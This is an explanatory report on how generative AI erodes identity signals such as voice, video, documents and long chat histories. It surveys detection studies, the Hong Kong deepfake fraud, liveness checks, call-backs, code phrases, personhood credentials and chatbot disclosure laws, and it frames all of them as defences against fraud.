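Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argues that many institutions designed their procedures when certain proofs were expensive to fabricate, and that a matching voice, a plausible document and a consistent persona are now cheap. The same change affects the evidence that individuals rely on:

| Signal | What made it hard to fake | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
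| Consistent biography | Someone had to remember every invented detail | Software stores the details and gives them to a model |
| Long chat history | Each target took hours of writing | A model writes the messages |
| Photographs | The operator needed many pictures of one person | Image generators can make new ones |
| Documents | Forgery took skill | Websites sell convincing images of documents |
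| Voice | Few people can imitate another voice well | Software can clone a voice from a short recording |
| Video call | The caller needed the right face | Software can replace the caller's face during the call |

Forged identity documents have become much cheaper. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) describes an underground website that sold realistic images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, good enough to pass identity checks on major platforms. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them.

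The best measurements of a signal losing its value come from hiring, where this can happen without fraud. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million applications on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some of its members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job. Until then, applicants whose letters closely matched the job description had been more likely to hear back from the employer. After the launch, the correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%.

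The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell them apart from letters written with it. People who wrote a good letter themselves lost some of the benefit. Employers began to rely more on applicants' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. The tool may not have caused all of these changes, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.

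*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from the same website to estimate what would happen if writing stopped being a costly signal altogether. In its model, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding that total hiring did not change, because employers can fill as many jobs as before with less suitable people.

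### What a passed check is worth

Suppose that a target thinks there is a 20% chance that a contact is fake, and asks for a video call. If 99% of genuine contacts and 5% of fake ones would pass, the chance that a contact who passes is fake is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.05}{0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.99} \approx 0.012$$

or 1.2%. If better software lets 80% of fakes pass, the same successful call leaves a 17% chance, hardly less than before the call.

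| Fake contacts that would pass | Chance of a fake after a pass | Chance of a fake after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 96% |
| 50% | 11% | 93% |
| 80% | 17% | 83% |
| 99% | 20% | 20% |

If genuine contacts rarely fail a check, failing it is strong evidence that a contact is fake, even after passing has become nearly worthless as evidence that one is genuine. A call is therefore still worth trying, as is asking whether the contact is an AI, because a fake may fail.

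Targets may try to make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it, but ten items from one contact are much weaker evidence than ten from unconnected sources. An operator who can produce a convincing photograph can probably also produce a matching document and voice. If a contact has a 20% chance of being fake, and 80% of fakes and 99% of genuine contacts pass any given check, then passing ten independent checks lowers that chance to about 3%. But if the same 80% of fakes pass all ten, and genuine contacts also pass or fail them together, passing ten lowers it only to 17%, the same as passing one. Real cases lie somewhere in between.

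### How well people spot forged faces and voices

A deepfake is an image, recording or video in which AI has created or altered a person's appearance or voice. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants and put people's accuracy in spotting deepfakes at 55.5%, a figure that articles about fraud often quote. The margin of error runs from 48.9% to 62.1%, which includes the 50% that guessing would give.

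The preprint of the analysis, *As good as chance*, gives average detection accuracies of 62% for audio, 57% for video, 53% for images and 52% for text. It also reports 65% in experiments that tried to improve detection, for example through training with feedback or help from AI. Another review, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (2025), describes the results of such attempts as mixed. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 56% for still photographs of faces across 36 studies, and 62% in experiments designed to raise it.

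These averages include many older deepfakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video models to make clips of a single person speaking, much like what a target would see on a call. People correctly identified 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones. At these rates, if a contact has a 20% chance of being fake, a video that looks real lowers that chance only to 13%. A video that looks fake raises it to 35%, so the contact is still more likely to be genuine.

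People often mistake a cloned voice for the real one, even when asked to compare the two. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played pairs of short clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, listeners heard a single speaker about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener made that mistake only 11% of the time. The researchers had not told these listeners that some voices might be artificial, and the target of an unexpected call gets no such warning either. But the listeners did not know the speakers, so the test doesn't show how well a clone would deceive a speaker's family or friends.

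When asked directly whether each voice was AI, another 300 people recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested 22 people on the openings of scam calls, and they did worse than chance. The sample was small, and a live call would give listeners more evidence than these clips, which lasted only 10 to 15 seconds.

People have also become more suspicious of real voices. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compares a test of 472 people in 2021 with one of 1,768 people in 2026. Accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so honest callers now have more trouble proving that they are real. Accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%. More suspicious listeners should have caught more fakes if the fakes had stayed the same, so the fakes had probably improved.

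Detection software can help, but its accuracy depends heavily on what produced the fake. A detector in the same voice study was 94.5% accurate in 2026, but Shykula and colleagues found that leading video detectors did little better than chance on their new clips.

In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that viewers notice deepfakes unconsciously. They recorded brain activity and eye movements while people watched silent videos of celebrities, and found no significant difference between real videos and deepfakes. They conclude that protection must come from technology and platforms instead of viewers. However, their participants rejected about 73% of the manipulated clips, so they must have noticed something the equipment did not pick up. The deepfakes came largely from an older collection, which may explain why people did better than in more recent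 tests.

### The Hong Kong video call

In January 2024, a company employee in Hong Kong joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, then authorised transfers of about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). According to Ferrara's summary of the police account, the fraudsters began with a phishing message, built the meeting from publicly available video and voice recordings, and followed it with instructions that resembled the company's normal routine.

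Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, adds that the fraudsters had prepared the deepfakes before the call. A recording does not require live face-swapping, although researchers sometimes cite the case as an example of its danger. A recording can't answer a question its maker did not expect, so a question about a shared project might have stopped the fraud, although the fraudsters could have blamed the connection or ended the call.

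The meeting also illustrates the mistake of counting related signals separately. The same fraudsters were behind every familiar face and the phishing message that led to the meeting, but each face seemed to the employee to be another person confirming that the request was legitimate.

### Liveness checks

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. Some checks require the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Others examine the picture for unnatural textures or lighting, or for physical signs such as a pulse. Changing the required action each time defeats a simple recording, but face-swapping software can copy its operator's movements. The check then has to find visual errors that appear when the software copies those movements in real time.

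In October 2026, Firc, Drtil and colleagues compared requests of this kind in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 using two face-swapping tools to show another person's face. In each session, they held still for two seconds and then performed a random series of actions while a detector checked for signs of manipulation.

The detector rated a randomly chosen fake session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 88% of the time when people held still and 99% of the time over the series of actions. Turning or leaning the head gave good results with both tools, and combining two actions did so with one of them. The other kinds of action showed no consistent benefit. With only six volunteers, the study could not reliably rank the actions, and Firc and colleagues recommend retesting them as face-swapping tools change.

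The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 fake sessions and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine ones. If these rates held elsewhere, a pass would reduce a 20% chance of a fake to 0.8%, so a good liveness check can restore much of the value video calls have lost. But nearly a third of the contacts who failed would be genuine, and a company would need a fair way to give them a second chance. The results also depend on the detector. Someone who asks a date to turn their head during an ordinary video call has to judge the result by eye, and the study did not test how well people do this.

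Repeated attempts weaken any such check. Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Live*, a paper by a company that develops liveness technology, point out that automated attackers can try many times, so even a low error rate lets some through. If a check wrongly accepts 1% of fakes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

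or 63%. A platform that reports a 99% success rate against fakes may therefore still admit a persistent one, unless it limits attempts or connects those that come from the same source.

### Real people behind false identities

Better detection of fakes does not help when the evidence is real but belongs to someone else. An account with ten years of posts and hundreds of friends is hard to create quickly, so people reasonably treat it as a sign of a real person. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) connects the reliability of online profiles to the effort of adding friends and evaluating profiles. But an account's owner can sell it, or a thief can take it over, so a deceiver can get ten years of history without building it. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores, which have the same weakness if a worker can rent an account from someone with good reviews.

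Applicants for remote jobs can borrow a real person's identity or presence in several ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT in apparent attempts to get technology jobs under false identities. Their behaviour matched publicly reported schemes connected to North Korea, but OpenAI could not determine their location or nationality. They generated CVs for particular job advertisements, with consistent work histories, education and references. Similar applicants OpenAI had caught earlier claimed to have worked for prominent companies.

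The organisers also tried to recruit people in the US to receive company laptops, which the organisers or their contractors would then control remotely. An employer that checked the delivery address would find a real home and resident, even though someone elsewhere was doing the work.

A deceiver can also hire someone to take the check. OpenAI found signs that some operators in Africa, apparently contractors for the main group, were posing as job applicants. In a romance scam, a stand-in can appear on a short video call. A liveness check would not stop this, because the stand-in is a real person and may match the photographs.

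A human stand-in is more likely to deceive a target who doesn't already know the person being impersonated. In the experiment by Arisoy and colleagues, participants recognised human look-alikes of celebrities as impostors 95% of the time, but accepted 32% of deepfakes of people they knew well from the media. A fraudster impersonating a target's boss would therefore do better with a deepfake than with a look-alike. A stand-in can work for an invented girlfriend, because the target has never met her and the operator can use photographs of the stand-in from the start.

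Even when the right person passes a check, someone else can take over afterwards. The job applicants used ChatGPT to complete coding assignments and answer interview questions live, so the employer might hear a model's answers from a real applicant. After the interview, anyone with access to the laptop could do the work. Similarly, a verified dating profile shows who was in front of the camera on the day of the check, but not who has written the messages since. Scam compounds already pass targets from one worker to another, and a switch from a worker to software would be no more visible to the target.

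The case is good evidence of how people combine false and real identities, but OpenAI could not tell how many of the job applications succeeded.

### A real identity with bad intent

Identity checks can discourage people from stealing under their own names by making punishment more likely. *Notes on signaling theory* gives the example of drivers who could get through traffic with a fake police siren but don't, because the penalty is too severe. A real name has a similar effect only if someone is likely to trace and punish its owner. It won't deter a fraudster whom the police can't reach, and if the fraudster is using someone else's identity, the police may go to that person instead. Neither identity checks nor personhood credentials, which are digital proofs that the holder is a real and distinct person, can reveal bad intent.

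In romance-baiting, patience is much of the evidence of good intent. In Przepiorka and Diekmann's terms, someone who spends two months on a relationship before asking for anything seems to value the future more than a quick gain. Fifteen hours of messages for an expected $100 paid a human operator less than $7 an hour. If a model can write the same messages for a few dollars, patience no longer distinguishes a sincere partner from a scammer.

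A successful withdrawal is even weaker evidence that a trading platform is honest, because a fake platform can afford to allow one. If a target deposits $500 and gets $200 back, the fraudsters have paid with the target's own money and still hold $300.

### Why targets skip checks or excuse failures

An identity check only helps if someone makes it, and asking for proof is uncomfortable once two people are close. Asking to see the passport of a partner of two months implies that they may be a criminal, and if they are genuine, the question could damage the relationship.

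This discomfort can affect how many deceivers there are. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) analyses a game in which people decide whether to pretend to be something they are not, and their targets decide how hard to look for them. It finds that the amount of pretence depends on how much the targets care about catching it, and not on what the pretenders want. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a check costs the target *k* in trouble and embarrassment, catches a fake with probability *a*, and prevents a loss of *L*. If a share *m* of contacts are fake, checking is worthwhile when

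$$m \times a \times L > k$$

The share of fakes settles near *k* / (*aL*), where *k* is the burden of asking in dollars, *a* is the chance that a check catches a fake, and *L* is the loss that catching it prevents. If the share falls below that level, targets stop checking and deception becomes more attractive, and if it rises above, targets check more and deceivers give up. If a check catches half of all fakes, each catch prevents a loss of $5,000, and asking is a $20 nuisance, the share is 0.8%. If affection makes asking feel as bad as losing $500, it is 20%.

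In this version, better fakes raise the share of fakes by making checks less accurate. If a check caught only one fake in ten instead of one in two, the share would be five times as high. Cheaper fakes do not directly change the share, because targets respond by checking more often. Real targets do not know how common fakes are and adjust slowly, if at all, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact numbers.

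Reluctance to ask for proof can be reasonable. In laboratory experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland, Przepiorka and Diekmann let players send a costly signal of their trustworthiness. This did not increase trust overall, and under some conditions reduced it. They attribute the result to the many players who had a selfish reason to cheat but acted honourably anyway. Where most people are honest, demanding proof can do more harm than good, which is why people need a strong reason to start asking for it.

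Authority can discourage checks as effectively as affection does. Ashraf argues that interrupting a confidential meeting with senior colleagues to verify who was there would have made the Hong Kong employee seem unprofessional. He found no documented attempt to confirm the request by another route. His account relies on other people's reports, and he promotes his own method of prevention, but the explanation is plausible because many employees would hesitate to ask their finance director to prove his identity.

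Rapport also changes how people interpret a failed check. In Gressel and colleagues' week-long texting trial, participants readily accepted excuses for forgotten names. A target may be just as willing to blame a frozen picture on a poor connection, or to believe that a camera is broken. Suppose that the target in the earlier example uses the better video call, which only 5% of fakes would pass, but excuses half of all failures. The share of fakes that the target accepts rises to

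$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525$$

Almost all genuine contacts are accepted too, so the chance that an accepted contact is fake rises from 1.2% to about 12%. The target's forgiveness has removed most of the protection, even though the call is as hard to fake as before.

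## Checks that do not depend on the conversation

A check works against a skilled deceiver only if talking well does not help them pass it. A life story, a video call and an answer to a test question all come from whoever is being checked, so a better performance makes each of them more convincing. The phone number on the back of a bank card comes from the bank, so a caller cannot change it by being charming.

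### Calling back on an independent number

An out-of-band check tests a claim through a channel that the contact did not supply and does not control. Suppose a caller says he works on a bank's fraud team and tells a customer to move her savings. She hangs up and dials the number on her bank card. The caller's voice, manner and knowledge of her account no longer matter, because he is not on the new call. If she dialed a number he had texted her instead, she would probably reach him or a partner.

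The Hong Kong employee who joined a faked video meeting could have phoned the finance director on a number from the company directory, a check that would not have relied on anyone who appeared in the meeting.

Calling back fails when the fraudster has taken over the real channel, such as a colleague's email account. It also works poorly against an invented persona, such as a girlfriend, because every number for her leads to the operator. The target can still check claims about an employer or an investment firm by contacting the organisation directly.

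### Agreed phrases

Families and colleagues can also agree on a code phrase in advance. For *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed a woman who knew older people targeted by fake emergency calls in AI-generated voices. After a neighbour lost $15,000, the woman's family chose code words to confirm that a relative's call for help was real.

Cloning software can copy a grandson's voice, but it can't supply a phrase that he and his grandmother agreed on in private. Two words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 give four million possibilities, so a fraudster is very unlikely to guess the phrase and more likely to offer an excuse, such as being too frightened to remember it. The family therefore needs a rule that if the caller can't give the phrase, the grandmother hangs up and calls her grandson back. She must also wait for the caller to say the phrase, since saying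 it first would give it away.

A phrase agreed on with an online friend offers no such protection, because the operator helped choose it and software can store it with the persona's other details.

### A second approver

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. If each would miss a fraud 30% of the time and they judge it independently, both miss it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If the second person approves whatever the first has approved, both miss it 30% of the time. Two employees who both attended the Hong Kong meeting would have relied on the same fake colleagues. The second approver therefore needs separate evidence, such as the account details in a supplier's original contract.

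An individual target can ask a relative or friend to look at a proposed investment. That person's judgement is independent of the conversation, and they have less reason to excuse the persona's mistakes. But the target has to choose to ask, and the persona can discourage this by requesting secrecy or describing the family as controlling.

### Payment delays and warnings

A bank that suspects fraud can hold a payment. The delay removes the urgency that many phone scams depend on. It gives the customer time to call back, and the bank time to find out whether other customers have reported the same recipient. A short delay works less well against romance-baiting, because an operator who has already waited six weeks can wait a few more days. He can also tell the target in advance that banks obstruct customers who want to invest elsewhere.

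UK Finance thinks name checks and warnings work better against diverted payments than against fraudulent recipients, which is plausible. However, its totals do not isolate the effect of a warning or a hold, because criminals may also have changed their methods. In a fairer test, banks would hold a random half of suspicious payments and only warn the customers making the rest, then compare the two groups' losses over several months, including money sent through other banks.

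Romance scams give a bank several opportunities to intervene, because victims often pay many times. Suppose that a victim would make ten equal payments, and that each hold has a 10% chance of ending the fraud before the money leaves. The expected number of payments that still go through is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.9^k \approx 5.9$$

so the holds save about 41% of the money. But if one victim in ten listens to the first hold and the other nine ignore every hold, the saving is only 10%. The benefit depends heavily on whether people who dismiss one intervention might accept a later one.

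Banks also have to notice when small payments add up. The British victim who made 403 payments sent about £180 each time on average, so a rule that held only payments above £1,000 might have caught few of them. A bank would have to total the payments over time, much as a scam detector has to read a whole conversation.

### How a personhood credential works

Each of these checks tests a particular claim or payment. Personhood credentials are meant to stop one operator from posing as hundreds of people. A credential proves that its holder is a real and distinct person, but need not reveal who. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea, drawing on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography.

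1. **Enrolment.** A person shows an issuer, such as a government office, evidence that depends at some point on physical presence. A passport would do, because its holder once had to go through in-person steps to get it. The issuer checks that it has not already given this person a credential, then issues one to their phone.
2. **Use.** A dating site asks for proof of personhood. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The site learns that the visitor holds a valid credential that has not yet opened an account there, but does not learn a name.
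3. **Limits.** The holder has a separate pseudonym for each site. A site can therefore refuse someone a second account, or stop a banned user from returning. Two sites cannot match their pseudonyms, even if the issuer helps them.
4. **Renewal.** The credential expires or requires a fresh check from time to time, which limits how long a thief or buyer can use it.

Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single institution decides who can take part online. If a site accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, a person can open at most five accounts there.

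Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use an AI agent to deceive people through a verified dating account. They argue that one profile would succeed less often than many profiles, each designed for a different target. But the trafficked worker in Myanmar used one persona to reach more than 100 people at once. To restrict this kind of fraud, a dating site would also have to limit how many new conversations each verified account can start.

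### Carrying the proof to any website

European Union governments may soon provide the starting point for such a system. EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet, an app that stores official credentials, by December 2026. The wallet holds a set of state-issued identity data unique to each person within that country.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using this wallet so that a person vouches for every client (a browser or other program) that visits participating sites. If sites checked the wallet directly, each would have to register under rules that apply from 24 December 2026, and sites could recognise the same person from one visit to the next. Porcelli therefore puts a single registered issuer between the wallet and the sites. The wallet proves to the issuer that it holds valid identity data, without disclosing a name. The issuer then signs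 a limited number of digital tokens, and the browser uses one for each session on a site.

The issuer signs these tokens without seeing them, using a blind signature. In a simplified version, the browser chooses a secret number *m* and disguises it with a random number *r*. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. The three numbers are related so that

$$(m \times r^e)^d \equiv m^d \times r \pmod n$$

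where "mod *n*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The browser sends the disguised number on the left, the issuer raises it to the power *d*, and the browser divides the result by *r*. That leaves *m*ᵈ, the issuer's signature on a number it has never seen.

For example, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and suppose the browser chooses *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the issuer the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28. The browser halves this to get the signature, 14. Any site can check the signature by calculating 14³ = 2,744 and confirming that the remainder is 5, the value of *m*. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, so it cannot recognise the token (5, 14) when the browser spends it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

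This is still a proposal, and the wallet lacks a feature the proposal needs. According to Porcelli, as of the end of October 2026 the specification lets a user create several pseudonyms with the same issuer and delete old ones, so one person could return for more tokens under a new pseudonym. The specification's developers have kept a strict limit on pseudonyms as a requirement but do not yet support it. The official sample wallet app also leaves zero-knowledge proofs switched off.

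### Credentials that people lend, sell or give up under pressure

An operator who cannot forge a credential can pay someone for one. Porcelli cites Idena, which verified people through tests they all took at the same time. Organisers paid participants for access to their accounts, and 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include getting past identity checks, at a median price of $25, which would be 50 cents per target if spread over 50 targets.

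Scam compounds may not have to pay for credentials. A syndicate that holds 300 workers and their passports could force each worker to enrol. Each credential would be valid and belong to a real person.

Adler and colleagues reply that credentials limit the damage even when some are misused. If a site bans an operator's account, the operator cannot open another without finding a new person whose credential they can use. Porcelli's tokens give up part of this advantage to protect privacy. A site cannot tell that two tokens came from the same person, so it cannot keep a banned visitor out. The system can only cap how many sessions each stock of tokens allows. Porcelli would eventually replace the tokens with a separate pseudonym for each site, which would make bans possible, but wallets cannot yet provide this.

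Neither design shows who wrote a message or whether its sender is honest. Porcelli explicitly allows a program to spend its owner's tokens. A website's publisher could also display a badge showing that a person vouches for the site, and a fraudster could get one for a fake trading platform.

### Surveillance and exclusion

If the state runs the issuer in Porcelli's system, it can learn who holds tokens and how often they collect new ones, but not which sites they visit. It can also revoke a person's identity data, so they cannot get more tokens once their current ones expire. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and that readers might dismiss anyone who posts without one. They recommend a choice of issuers, minimal record-keeping and outside audits. These safeguards help most where people can already hold their government to account.

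Some people cannot enrol. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. Porcelli's system would exclude anyone without a suitable device or an EU wallet.

Others have documents but cannot complete the checks. Oommen and Sharma studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove their identity to government services, using 219 Reddit posts and interviews with 16 people (13 elsewhere in the paper). One woman had to leave a login page to get a code from her email, and when she returned, she had to start again with a new code. Another had to say her Social Security number aloud in a government office because she could not read the screen. The study did not cover personhood credentials, but enrolling for them could involve the same photographs, codes and office visits.

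Oommen and Sharma show that an inaccessible check can make people less secure, because someone who must use the service finds another way to finish, such as giving a helper her password. Some interviewees preferred face scans that guide the user with sound and vibration, and one had successfully shown her documents to a trained employee on a video call. Several wanted a digital credential they could reuse after a single check. A personhood credential could therefore reduce the burden on blind users if issuers offered more than one accessible way to enrol.

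### Laws that require AI to identify itself

Some laws require companies to tell people when they are talking to AI. In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has done so since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers must design chatbots and similar systems to inform people from the first interaction, unless the use of AI is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and this requirement has applied to older systems since 2 December. The law firm Cobalt notes that the EU postponed other parts of the Act in July but kept the August date for Article 50.

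In the United States, most such duties come from the states. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Congress has done little to regulate AI. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve state laws on companion chatbots, three of which were in effect by September.

| Place | Who has to disclose | Position in early December 2026 |
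|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers of AI that interacts directly with people | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California | Operators of companion chatbots | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | Providers of companion chatbots | In force |
| Nine other states | Mostly providers of companion chatbots | Due in 2027, with a disputed date for Connecticut |

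Tobey and colleagues list Connecticut's law among the nine that take effect in 2027, but *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* gives 1 October 2026 as the start date for the same bill. Companies that break New York's companion law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California lets injured people sue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

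National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) lists California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah as states that also have rules covering more than companion chatbots. Maine's law applies to chatbots used in trade with consumers when a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*. On its face, that description fits an automated persona selling a fake investment.

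### Why disclosure laws bind honest companies most

A regulator can fine a company that has an address, customers and a bank account. An anonymous fraudster abroad already risks prison for fraud, so a fine for failing to label a chatbot is unlikely to deter him.

The law also leaves out some of the ways scammers use AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, exempt AI-written replies that a person has properly reviewed and sent. A scam worker who checks ChatGPT's drafts and pastes them into a chat might therefore not have to tell the target about the AI under this rule, although the fraud remains a crime. The guidelines cover open-source chatbots, but not a model released on its own. Someone who builds a chatbot from such a model takes on the duty to disclose, which a criminal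 will ignore.

Disclosure laws can still help, because under them an unlabelled chatbot is more likely to be fraudulent. If 10 of every 1,000 chatbots that contact people are fraudulent and none are labelled, 1% of the unlabelled ones are fraudulent. If 95% of the honest chatbots identify themselves and none of the fraudulent ones do, about 50 honest and 10 fraudulent ones remain unlabelled, and the share rises to roughly 17%. A target who discovers that an unlabelled contact is a machine therefore has a much better reason to leave. But she has to discover it first, and she may wrongly take the missing label as a sign that the contact is human.

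### An online friend of six weeks recommends an investment

Ruth, a retired teacher, met Daniel in an online hiking group. They have written to each other every day for six weeks. He says he is an engineer working abroad, and he has appeared on a short video call. Now he sends her a link to a trading platform where he has done well, and suggests she start with $5,000.

Ruth first considers whether the law would have ensured that she was told if Daniel were a machine. He has never said that he is an AI, but neither a person nor a fraudulent chatbot would say so. His profile also has a verified-person badge based on a personhood credential. The badge shows that somebody enrolled for the credential, but not that this person writes the messages or wants to help her.

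She then finds the main phone number of Daniel's employer on its official website and calls. The receptionist says the company does not give out information about staff, so she still does not know whether he works there. When she mentions the call to Daniel, he says he is a contractor. An agreed phrase would not help either, because she and Daniel share no secret from before they met online.

Her sister reads the messages in one evening. She notices that Daniel has given two different home towns and that he started mentioning his profits soon after Ruth told him about her pension. Ruth thinks her sister is being unfair and tries to send the money anyway. Her bank holds the payment until the next day and asks whether someone she met online suggested it.

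During the delay, Ruth looks up the platform in the financial regulator's public register of authorised firms. She finds a firm with almost the same name and calls the number listed in the register. The firm tells her that it has never heard of the platform. Daniel can offer an explanation for this too, but he cannot change the register or the firm's answer. Ruth cancels the payment.

If the firm had confirmed that the platform was its own, she would have ruled out this particular fraud but not a bad investment. She could also have refused at the start without finding out who Daniel was. Suppose that an honest recommendation would earn her $100 more than an investment she chose herself, and a fraudulent one would cost her all $5,000. With *p* as the chance of fraud, refusing is the better choice when

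$$p \times 5{,}000 > (1-p) \times 100$$

or when *p* is above about 2%. Six weeks of kind messages from someone she has never met cannot bring the risk that low. If Daniel is honest, her refusal costs him nothing, and they can go on writing about hiking.
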